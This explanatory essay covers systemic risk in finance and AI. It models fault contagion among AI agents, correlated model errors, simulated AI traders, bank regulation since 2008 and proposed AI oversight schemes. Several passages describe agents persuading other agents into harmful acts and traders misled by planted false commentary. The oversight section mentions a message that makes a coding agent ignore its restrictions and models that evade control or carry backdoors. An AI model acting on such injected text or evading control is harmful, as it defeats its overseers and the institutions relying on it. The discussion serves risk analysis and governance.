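In the Flash Crash, firms affected each other through prices. AI agents can also affect each other directly, because they share passwords, tools and files and read each other's messages. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use an epidemic model to work out how far a fault could spread this way. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

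Suppose a bank runs thousands of agents, each with links to 30 others on average, and a compromised agent has a 5% chance of passing the compromise along any one link. The branching ratio is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If it were below 1, an outbreak would fizzle out after a few agents, however many the bank had. Above 1, an outbreak may reach a large share *S* of all agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*nS*).

When a share *S* of the other agents is compromised, an average of *nS* links carry the fault to any given agent. The chance that none does is e^(−*nS*), which is also the share of agents that escape, so 1 − *S* = e^(−*nS*). This equation has no simple solution, but a computer can easily find *S*.

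| Branching ratio | Share of agents affected in a large outbreak | Cap with five isolated segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 16% |

The last column shows the benefit of splitting the agents into five equal groups with no links between them. An outbreak that starts in one group cannot leave it, so at a branching ratio of 1.5 it affects at most 58% of that group, or about 12% of all agents.

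This cap may be too pessimistic because it assumes that agents keep as many links as before, all now inside their own group. If the bank instead cut every link between groups, an average agent would lose four-fifths of its links, the branching ratio would drop to 0.3, and no large outbreak could happen. The bank would also lose whatever work agents did through those links.

The cap holds only for an outbreak that starts in one group. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who compromises an agent in each of the five groups can reach the full 58%. Segmentation therefore protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker, especially since AI may make it easy to try many entry points.

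The model also assumes a random network, in which any two agents are equally likely to share a link. Real networks often have hubs, which can make contagion much worse. In a random network where agents have 10 links on average and each link carries a fault 5% of the time, the branching ratio is 0.5. If instead 99% of agents have 8 links and 1% have 208, the average is still 10, but about a fifth of all links lead to a hub, and a hub can infect 207 others. This raises the branching ratio to about 2.4, so a bank that checked only the average number of links would underestimate its risk.

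Failures may also spread through a second network, in which one agent persuades another to do something harmful without hacking it, for example by claiming that a manager has approved a payment. Nagaraj and Lee give persuasion its own branching ratio and add it to the technical one. If the ratio is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for persuasion, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but their sum is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents. Dividing up passwords and servers would do little to protect an agent that believes whatever other agents write.

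Adding the two ratios is valid only if an agent that has been tricked can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can only trick other agents, the larger ratio determines whether the fault keeps spreading, and 0.8 is safe. Nobody has measured either ratio in a working system. Still, persuasion is worth planning for separately because its remedies are different. A developer can label which text comes from the user and which from another agent, and ensure that one agent's request never carries the user's authority.

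Contagion can also run back and forth between different kinds of network. Kolt and colleagues mention power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause more power cuts. A model that includes only the agents would leave out this feedback.

### Faults that hit everyone at once

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that adding more agents never removes the risk they all share. Insurers can't predict a single house fire, but the average cost of a million policies is fairly steady because most houses burn separately. Agents built on one model share a fault, so they can fail together, like houses on a single flood plain.

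For example, each agent in a very large group might lose 1 on average through its own separate faults and face a 1% chance of a fault in the shared model that costs every agent 100. The expected loss per agent is 1 + 1% of 100 = 2. Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger of a bad outcome by expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In a group this large, the separate faults average out to a loss of 1 per agent. The worst 5% therefore consists of the 1% of cases with a shared fault, where the loss per agent is 101, and another 4% without one, where it is 1. The average is (101 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 21.

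With no shared fault, this figure would fall towards 1 as the group grew. With it, the figure stays near 21 whether there are ten thousand agents or ten million. In general, the tail loss for a very large group is

*Mp* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*,

where *M* is the loss from the shared fault, *p* its probability, *τ* the level of the tail measure (here 95%) and *μ* the average individual loss. The number of agents does not appear. The formula applies when *p* is no larger than 1 − *τ*.

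These parameters, like those in the monograph, are illustrative. The theorem establishes that shared risk puts a floor under the tail loss, but whether the floor is 21 or 2.1 depends on how likely a shared fault is and how much loss it causes. Nagaraj and Lee call measuring this the central open problem. A common shock that harms every agent only slightly would not require a new regulator.

Using several models instead of one mainly reduces losses in the rarest disasters. Suppose five models each ran a fifth of the agents, and each had an independent 1% chance of a fault. One fault would then cause an average loss of 20 per agent across the group instead of 100, but faults would occur nearly five times as often. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases would still be 21, but in the worst 1% it would fall from 101 to about 23. Whether variety looks worthwhile therefore depends on how much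 we care about the rarest disasters compared with merely bad years, and for the stability of a whole system, the rarest disasters matter most.

A company can also limit how many agents a fault reaches before anyone notices it. If it tries each update on a tenth of its agents first, the group's average loss from a bad update is 10 instead of 100, provided the problem shows up during the trial.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that detection cannot reduce irreversible harm from a shared fault at all. But they assume that detection comes after the harmful act, and they count human approval beforehand as prevention. Their result therefore does not show that monitoring is useless, since a monitor that can block a payment before it leaves the bank does what they recommend.

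### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Five models give the protection in that example only if they fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

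On the first leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the second leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time.

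Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer, and the scorer will record a shared error. This would happen most often with the most accurate models. Such mistakes seem unlikely to explain all of the gap between 33% and 60%, but they make the link between accuracy and shared errors less certain.

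Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject, so shared error explains only part of the 20%. But for a good candidate whom the models misjudge, applying to more firms would help much less than it used to.

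*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to trading. It tested seven models on 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then compared the remainders. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests had more similar remainders. Pooling models could remove only about half of the variance, however many were added, because the other half was common to all of them.

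The result is suggestive, but it rests on only seven models. These form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The remainders may also include sensible behaviour. If two models both traded sensibly on the same analysts' opinions, the method would count this as shared behaviour unexplained by the price gap. Ross and colleagues also found that coming from the same company had no significant effect, whereas Kim and colleagues found that it did. The evidence makes me-too behaviour among strong models likely, but the size of the shared risk remains unclear.

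### AI traders in simulated markets

Acting alike can be harmless, or even useful, when everyone is right. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a laboratory market that reliably produces bubbles and crashes with human traders. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, and the bubbles that did form were milder than those people usually produce. Their final portfolios were also more alike than those of human traders.

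Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market that shows both sides of this. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. As the share of language-model traders rose, prices followed the true value more closely. With no random traders, the average gap between price and true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

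The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary in every round, made up of eight messages claiming that the displayed true value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Every trade had pushed the price in the right direction when the messages were neutral. With the false messages, only 68% of trades by a Gemini model did so, 54% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

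The test was harsh because the messages told the traders to use the lower value and nothing contradicted them. There was no human group for comparison, so we cannot tell whether people would have done better. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the simulation cannot show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false story. It also does not test the claim in the paper's title, which rests mainly on the 64 scenarios. However, it clearly shows that the same agents can steady a market or wreck it, depending on the information they share.

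Failures could also spread through herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. Nagaraj and Lee report that Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding study of finance professionals, using language models instead. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Chains of copying appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models began to copy when it was profitable, but also made more unprofitable copying trades.

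Language models seem to herd less than people by default, but the person who writes their instructions can change that. In the same experiment, Hansen and Lee swapped the colours so that red stood for good news and green for bad, and restated the odds in full. About a quarter of the models' decisions then became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Agents from different developers might all share a habit like this because they learned it from the same human writing.

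Herding could create a common shock among agents that have no model in common. Suppose each agent would lose 1 on average if left alone, but also takes on a fraction of its peers' average loss by copying them. If that fraction is 10%, the average loss settles at 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1, and if it is 60%, the average loss is 2.5. So if agents copy one another more in a crisis, their losses all jump together. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this would follow, but they call the premise that agents copy more in a crisis a conjecture, and no experiment has yet tested it on AI agents.

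### Are complex systems bound to fail?

The models so far suggest that more connections mean more danger. In 1972, Robert May's *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* cast doubt on ecologists' belief that ecosystems with more species and more links between them were more stable.

May imagined *N* species, with a chance *C* that any one of them directly affects any other. The effects were random, helpful as often as harmful, with a typical strength *σ*. He measured *σ* against each species' own tendency to return to its normal numbers. When *N* is large, small disturbances almost certainly die away if

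*σ*√(*NC*) < 1,

and almost certainly grow if the left-hand side is above 1. With 100 species that each affect 10 others, *σ* must stay below about 0.32. With 400 species that each affect 40 others, it must stay below 0.16. A larger or better-connected system therefore needs weaker links to remain stable, and it can cross the limit suddenly.

May knew that real ecosystems are not random. He took his result as a reason to look for the structures that keep them stable, and noted that arranging species in loosely connected blocks would help. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that links between predators and prey also tend to stabilise a large system, because growing numbers of prey feed predators that then bring the numbers down. Competition and mutual benefit had the opposite effect. By the same logic, we would need to know what AI agents do to each other, such as whether they check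 or copy each other's work, before judging whether more links make them dangerous.

May's limit also concerns small disturbances around an equilibrium. It says little about the large shocks that ecological resilience is meant to cover.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with "interactive complexity", meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. They can happen even if every part is well made and everyone is competent.

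Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the command to close had been sent. Misleading readings convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they too can interact unexpectedly with other parts. He also saw a conflict in how to manage such plants. Their complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, but their tight coupling leaves no time for that and calls for strict central rules.

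The Flash Crash fits this description well, because the fund's program, the high-frequency traders and the investors' stop orders all worked as intended. But Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, and it is easy to find both in any system after it has failed. His theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a regulator who accepts that one is inevitable still can't tell how soon to expect it.

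Some dangerous and complex systems have very good safety records. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying US air traffic control, nuclear power operations and Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, young crews launch and land jets seconds apart on a crowded, moving deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations and found that their members trained constantly, watched each other's work and reported their own errors without fear of punishment. They also found an answer to Perrow's conflict in how crews shared authority. Crews followed strict ranks in routine work, but when trouble came, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and any sailor could stop a landing.

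The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views on another organisation with an excellent record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined the history of US nuclear weapons and found many false alarms and near misses, some of which the safety systems themselves had caused. No accidental nuclear explosion ever happened, so the optimists can also cite the case in their favour. Sagan thought that luck had played a larger part than the record suggested, and that the military had often hidden its errors instead of learning from them.

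High-reliability organisations had advantages that users of AI may lack. Their members spent years learning equipment that changed slowly, and they could practise most emergencies beforehand. A trading firm that adopts a new model every few months has to start much of that learning again. Unlike an aircraft carrier, a market in which thousands of firms' agents trade with each other has no one in command. Even a firm that runs its own agents very well can be ruined by other firms' agents.

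## What bank regulators learned about system-wide risk

In March 2008 Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, exceeded the capital standard for a well-capitalised bank. On Monday the 10th it had about $18 billion in cash and assets it could sell quickly. By Thursday night it had $2 billion, because lenders and clients had pulled out, and that weekend JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it with help from the US central bank. Regulators had checked whether Bear Stearns could absorb losses on its own assets, but had paid much less attention to who else held the same assets, who might stop lending to it, and what would happen to prices if everyone sold at once.

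### Why banks with enough capital failed together

Many banks owned securities backed by American home loans. Pooling loans from many states protects an investor if house prices fall only in Florida, but not if they fall across the country, as they did from 2006 onwards. Like the two banks that swapped loans, these banks had each spread their risks and ended up with the same weakness.

Banks also paid for long-term assets with short-term borrowing. A bank might fund 30-year home loans by borrowing for a few weeks at a time, expecting to renew each debt when it fell due. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had almost no exposure to risky American home loans. But the economist Hyun Song Shin later calculated that by the summer of 2007 only about 23% of its funding came from ordinary savers. In August, the markets that supplied much of the rest seized up. In September, savers queued in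 the street to withdraw their money, and in February 2008 the government took over the bank.

A bank has to sell assets when it cannot renew its borrowing or when it has to restore its ratio of capital to assets. Suppose a bank has £100 of assets, £4 of capital and a required ratio of 4%. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has £99 of assets and £3 of capital. At 4%, £3 supports only £75 of assets, so the bank must sell £24 worth. Those sales lower the value of the same assets at other banks, and some of those banks then have to sell too.

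More capital weakens this feedback. With £10 of capital and a required ratio of 10%, the same £1 loss would force the bank to sell only £9 of assets. Regulators could also relax the requirement at the right moment. If they let the first bank's ratio fall from 4% to 3%, it would not have to sell anything.

### The tools adopted after the crisis

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, responded by raising the basic capital requirement and adding buffers against system-wide risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, worked on how to let a giant bank fail safely. Each country then had to write the standards into its own law.

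| Tool | What triggers it | What it requires | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Nothing; it always applies | Shareholders' capital of 7% of risk-weighted assets, including a 2.5% buffer | A bank's losses exceeding its capital |
| Countercyclical buffer | A national authority's judgement that system-wide risk is building up | Usually up to 2.5% more | Banks cutting their lending in a crisis |
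| Systemic surcharge | A high score for size, complexity and links to other firms | 1% to 3.5% more | The failure of a bank on which many others depend |
| Stress test | A regular schedule, often yearly | Enough capital to survive an imagined crisis | Losses that recent experience would not suggest |
| Resolution plan | The authorities' judgement that a bank is failing | Debt that can absorb losses, and a plan to keep vital services running | Taxpayer bailouts and chaotic collapses |

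Risk weights make a bank hold more capital against riskier loans. Under the standard rules, a £100 loan to a company with no credit rating typically counts as £100, and a fairly safe home loan of the same size might count as £30. With a 7% capital requirement, the bank needs £7 of capital for the first and £2.10 for the second. Risk weights are still largely microprudential, because the weight on a home loan is the same whether one bank makes such loans or every bank does.

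Large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, which gives them a reason to produce low estimates, since these reduce the capital they must hold. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared 32 large banks and found that differences in their models could move an outlier bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that had begun to use such models. Loans covered by the models received lower risk estimates than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks charged higher interest on them, so they probably knew the loans were riskier than the models implied.

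The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by agreeing on an output floor, under which a bank using its own models may not report risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the standard rules give £100 billion and the bank's own models give £50 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion, and its capital requirement at 7% rises from £3.5 billion to about £5.1 billion.

The floor limits the benefit of gaming without making any model more accurate. It may also lead banks to prefer riskier loans. Once a bank has hit the floor, two loans with the same standard weight require the same capital, even if one is much safer, and the riskier loan pays more interest. European Union law began phasing in the floor in 2025, and the full 72.5% is due in 2030.

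### How the countercyclical buffer works

A countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times so that regulators can release it in bad ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to annual economic output and its long-term trend. If households and companies owe 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

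The suggested buffer is zero for gaps up to 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives 1.25%. For a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is £2.5 billion of extra capital.

Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer, but cuts take effect immediately. The buffer's main purpose is to keep credit flowing in a crisis. Raising it may also slow a boom by making loans more expensive, but the Basel Committee called this a side benefit, so it would be unfair to call the buffer a failure just because a boom continued.

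The committee also warned against following the formula mechanically. If GDP falls from 100 to 95 while private debt stays at 150, the debt ratio rises from 150% to about 158%, and the gap widens by nearly 8 points. The formula could then give almost the maximum buffer in the middle of a recession.

### The buffer's record in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first worldwide test of the countercyclical capital buffer, and few countries were ready for it. In early 2020, about a dozen of the 31 European countries that applied EU banking rules had a buffer above zero, ranging from 0.25% in France to 2.5% in Sweden and Norway. Across the euro area, the buffer came to only about 0.1% of risk-weighted assets. The United States had set its buffer at zero, so it had nothing to release.

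The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) reports that most authorities with a capital buffer in place reduced it. By the time of that review, no internationally active bank had failed or needed significant public money. Banks with plenty of capital above their requirements tended to lend more than those with little. The committee found some evidence that releasing capital had helped lending, but governments were also giving borrowers enormous support at the time, so the effect of any one measure was hard to isolate.

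In a second evaluation, the Basel Committee (2022) found further evidence that temporary cuts in capital requirements had supported lending. The evidence was weaker for the countercyclical buffer, perhaps because so few countries had used it. The case for the buffer therefore rests more on the argument about forced sales than on evidence that it has worked.

The pandemic also exposed a flaw in the design. The pandemic shock did not come from a credit boom, so even a perfect measure of the credit gap would not have shown a need to build a buffer beforehand. Some authorities now keep a "positive neutral" buffer in normal times, which does not depend on anyone spotting a crisis a year in advance. The Bank of England's has stood at 2% since July 2023. According to a later Basel Committee statement carried by Mondo Visione, authorities with such a buffer have found it helpful to have capital they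 can release in sudden shocks, though they were judging their own policy.

### Spotting a credit boom in time

The gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend is hard to measure in real time. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) compared the US gap that officials could have calculated at the time with the gap calculated later from the full data. The two often differed by as much as the gap itself. For most methods of estimating the trend, they had opposite signs 25% to 40% of the time.

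Revised statistics caused little of the difference, which came mainly from the difficulty of estimating the trend. When debt has grown quickly for three years, nobody can tell whether this is a temporary boom or a lasting change until data from later years arrive, and each possibility implies a different trend line. Banks get only a year's notice, and with most methods the estimates changed only modestly in that time, so the answer usually came too late for them as well.

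To test how this might mislead a regulator, Edge and Meisenzahl counted a gap as an alarm if it was in the highest tenth on record. With every method, at most 40% of the real-time alarms were still alarms once all the data were in. Several methods gave false alarms between 2001 and 2003. If regulators had acted on them in late 2001, just after a recession, American banks would have been $2.1 billion to $58.8 billion short of capital, depending on the size of the buffer and how cautious the banks were. Earlier research suggested that banks lend about $1.86 less for every dollar of capital they lack. At that rate, the largest shortfall would have reduced lending by roughly $109 billion, though banks might react differently to a new rule than to an ordinary shortage of capital.

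*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms of the gap but concludes that, across many countries and crises, it has been a robust single sign that financial weaknesses are building up. This is compatible with the findings of Edge and Meisenzahl, who studied only one country. Real-time estimates of the gap may have been high before most crises even if they later turned out to be wrong about the trend, but they may also have been high when no crisis followed. Whether the gap is reliable enough depends on how much harm false alarms do.

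### Banks that are too big to fail

If a bank is so large that its collapse would wreck the economy, lenders expect the government to rescue it, so they lend to it cheaply and it can take more risks than a smaller rival. A capital surcharge is meant to offset this. Each year the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists about 30 global banks based on scores for their size, links to other firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard their services would be to replace. A higher score means a higher surcharge, which also gives banks a reason to become less important to the financial system. Some banks have instead cut certain activities just before the regulators' year-end measurement and resumed them afterwards.

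Stress tests estimate whether a bank would survive a specified disaster, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Their record is mixed. In 2009 US regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, which helped restore confidence. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test, but by November Ireland needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. A test covers only the disasters its designers choose, and they may avoid one that the government cannot afford to fix.

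Resolution plans prepare for a bank that fails anyway. Their central idea is "bail-in", where the authorities write off some of the bank's debt or turn it into shares. Bondholders then bear the losses, and the bank can reopen after a weekend with new capital. To make this possible, the largest banks must fund themselves with shares and suitable debt equal to at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets.

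In 2021 the FSB evaluated these reforms. It found that the largest banks' capital ratios had doubled since 2011 and that investors seemed to take the threat of losses seriously. The banks' advantage in borrowing costs had shrunk since the crisis but had not disappeared. The FSB concluded that the reforms had brought net benefits, but that obstacles to winding up a large bank remained. None of the banks on its list had failed under the new rules, so the evaluation could not show whether governments would go through with a bail-in.

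### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which had $209 billion of assets and served technology companies, was not on the list. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance. The bank had invested much of its deposits in long-term, government-backed bonds, which carried low risk weights because default was very unlikely, but their prices fell when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

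Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion of deposits in the ten days before it failed in 2008, in what is still the largest US bank failure. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank lost two and a half times as much in one day. Its customers were a close network of start-ups and investors who warned one another online and could move money from their phones. Within days, regulators had also closed Signature Bank, and the government guaranteed all deposits at both banks to stop the panic from spreading. Silicon Valley Bank turned out to be systemically important, although the rules had not treated it that way.

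Stress tests would probably not have caught the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. After a 2018 law relaxed the rules for banks of its size, it did not have to take one until 2024. The US central bank's main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, which would have raised the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds.

Credit Suisse was on the list and had a resolution plan. At the end of 2022 its capital was 14.1% of risk-weighted assets, twice the basic 7%. But years of scandals and losses had driven customers to withdraw about 138 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter alone. In March 2023, with investors already nervous about American banks, the withdrawals sped up again. Over a weekend the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, with public guarantees. They also wiped out 16 billion francs of special bonds designed to absorb losses.

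The authorities had prepared a resolution plan that would have gone further, writing off or converting about 73 billion francs of debt, but they chose not to use it. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have triggered an international financial crisis. Imposing losses on bondholders around the world might have led them to abandon other banks, and nobody had ever tried such a bail-in on a global bank. There were also doubts about whether American law would let the Swiss convert bonds held in the United States. And although a bail-in would have supplied capital, Credit Suisse was losing its customers' trust, and they might have kept leaving anyway.

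The FSB later judged that the plan would have been a workable alternative. That may be right, but a government with a buyer available will usually prefer a sale to an untested plan. The sale also made the underlying problem worse, because Switzerland now has one giant global bank instead of two, and no Swiss rival is large enough to buy UBS.

### Lending outside the rules

Tighter rules for banks make it more attractive to lend through firms that aren't banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Greg Buchak and colleagues, 2018) found that non-bank lenders nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015, and attributed about 60% of this growth to the heavier regulation of banks. Funds, insurers and other non-banks now hold about half of the world's financial assets.

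This can be an improvement. Investors in a private credit fund, which lends directly to companies, usually cannot all withdraw their money overnight. If the loans go bad, the investors lose money but no bank has to close. However, some non-banks borrow heavily and can also be forced to sell assets. In September 2022, British pension funds that had used borrowed money to invest in government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

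The Basel Committee's credit gap counts borrowing from all lenders, because banks can suffer from a boom that others financed. But only banks have to hold the resulting capital buffer. If non-banks drive a boom, the buffer makes bank loans more expensive and may push more borrowers towards non-banks.

### The Bank of England and the AI boom

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that borrowing by AI companies is making stress in one area of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The Bank expects the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run vast data-centre networks, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The hyperscalers'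 total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

Some of those commitments do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. A separate company may borrow to build a data centre, for instance, while a hyperscaler promises to rent it or guarantees the loan. Lenders then find it harder to work out how much the hyperscaler might eventually owe.

Some of the financing is also circular. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, which makes demand look strong and helps everyone involved borrow more. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

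AI debt nearly reverses the pattern of 2007, when banks funded long-term assets with short-term loans. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that this debt has mostly had a term of more than ten years, while a data centre can become outdated much sooner if it cannot support the latest chips. Lenders with ten-year bonds cannot demand their money back overnight, so a run like Northern Rock's is less likely. But the data centre securing their loan may be worth little long before the borrower has repaid it.

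In July the Bank's staff also analysed a hypothetical crash in which US share prices fell by 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs jumped by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe bonds. British output would be 2.2 percentage points lower. UK banks had already passed stress tests at least as severe, so the staff expected them to cope.

That is reassuring about the banks, but in the staff's scenario the markets for British and American government bonds kept working. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. It also said in July that the danger had been contained so far because the stock of AI debt was modest, but that this was changing fast. It cited an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that private credit's share of AI financing had risen from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

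The countercyclical buffer is poorly suited to a boom like this. The hyperscalers' $305 billion of bonds equals about 1% of US GDP, so even if all of it were new American debt, it would widen the US credit gap by only about 1 point, and the buffer's formula does not respond until the gap passes 2 points. A boom can be dangerous because it is concentrated in a few connected companies, and a measure of total debt hardly reflects that concentration.

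Location is another obstacle, because under the Basel guidance the buffer on a loan depends on where the borrower is. The UK's 2% therefore does not apply when a British bank lends to a data centre in Texas, and the US rate is zero. British regulators can require their own banks to hold more, and the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, also publishes rules for a buffer on a single type of lending, such as home loans. Neither option would cover bond investors or private credit funds.

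On the day of its November warning, the Bank announced plans to cut capital requirements for British banks that lend mainly at home. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) put the cut at 0.3 percentage points, enough to free up around £100 billion of lending. A year earlier, Insurance Journal (2025) had reported the first reduction in UK bank capital requirements since the 2008 crisis, also accompanied by warnings about AI. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported that the Bank's benchmark for the main British banks is now about 13% of risk-weighted assets, down from 14%, and that the Bank said going much lower would risk instability.

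The cut and the warning are compatible if most of the danger lies outside British banks. Those banks are well capitalised, and more lending to British households and firms has obvious benefits. Katharine Braddick, a deputy governor, called the banks' resilience to a change of mood about AI "a very live part of our supervision" (Milliken and Seers, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). But banks also lend to the hedge funds and private credit funds that finance the boom, and losses at those funds could spread to the banks just after they had reduced their capital.

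## Proposals to regulate AI developers as banks are regulated

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection AI, called for "technoprudential" governance of AI. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman 2023) uses the word to mean finding and reducing risks to global stability without choking off innovation, as macroprudential bodies try to do in finance. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to coordinate the response to AI crises and deal directly with the largest technology companies. They also proposed a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and something like arms control between the United States and China.

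They did not specify what the board would measure or when it would act. They argued that the rules must be watertight in every country because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage. No financial regulator meets that standard, and bank rules have always had gaps, as the growth of lending outside them shows. Such a board might reduce the risks that leading developers share, but it could hardly guarantee that nobody releases a dangerous model.

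### A route from discovery to action

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) provides much of the missing detail. Its proposal covers the models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. These are often the most capable versions, but most existing rules apply only once a product is released.

Half of the scheme is meant to ensure that when somebody discovers a danger, the people who could act on it hear in time. "Finders" would send a government coordinator structured reports of dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is evading control, security breaches, and flaws such as hidden backdoors. Finders include developers' test teams, independent researchers, government evaluators and hired red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The coordinator would rank each report by severity and pass it to one of four groups of "defenders", which specialise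 in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have agreed its responses in advance, such as cutting off a network or revoking access. Mehta adapted this process from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists.

Suppose a tester finds a message that makes one company's coding agent ignore its restrictions. The company can fix its own agent, but it may never learn that the same message works on a rival's. A coordinator that receives reports from both companies could notice the shared flaw and warn other developers.

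No US agency can currently demand such reports. Mehta suggests a voluntary pilot in which developers would send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess them. The agencies could use the pilot to work out forms and procedures, but the developer with the worst news would have the strongest reason not to report it.

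### Three scores and a worked example

The other half of Mehta's scheme uses three scores to decide how tightly to restrict each system. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations. *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system so far in the industry. *R* is the model's reach, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. Mehta compares the result to a bank's risk-weighted assets.

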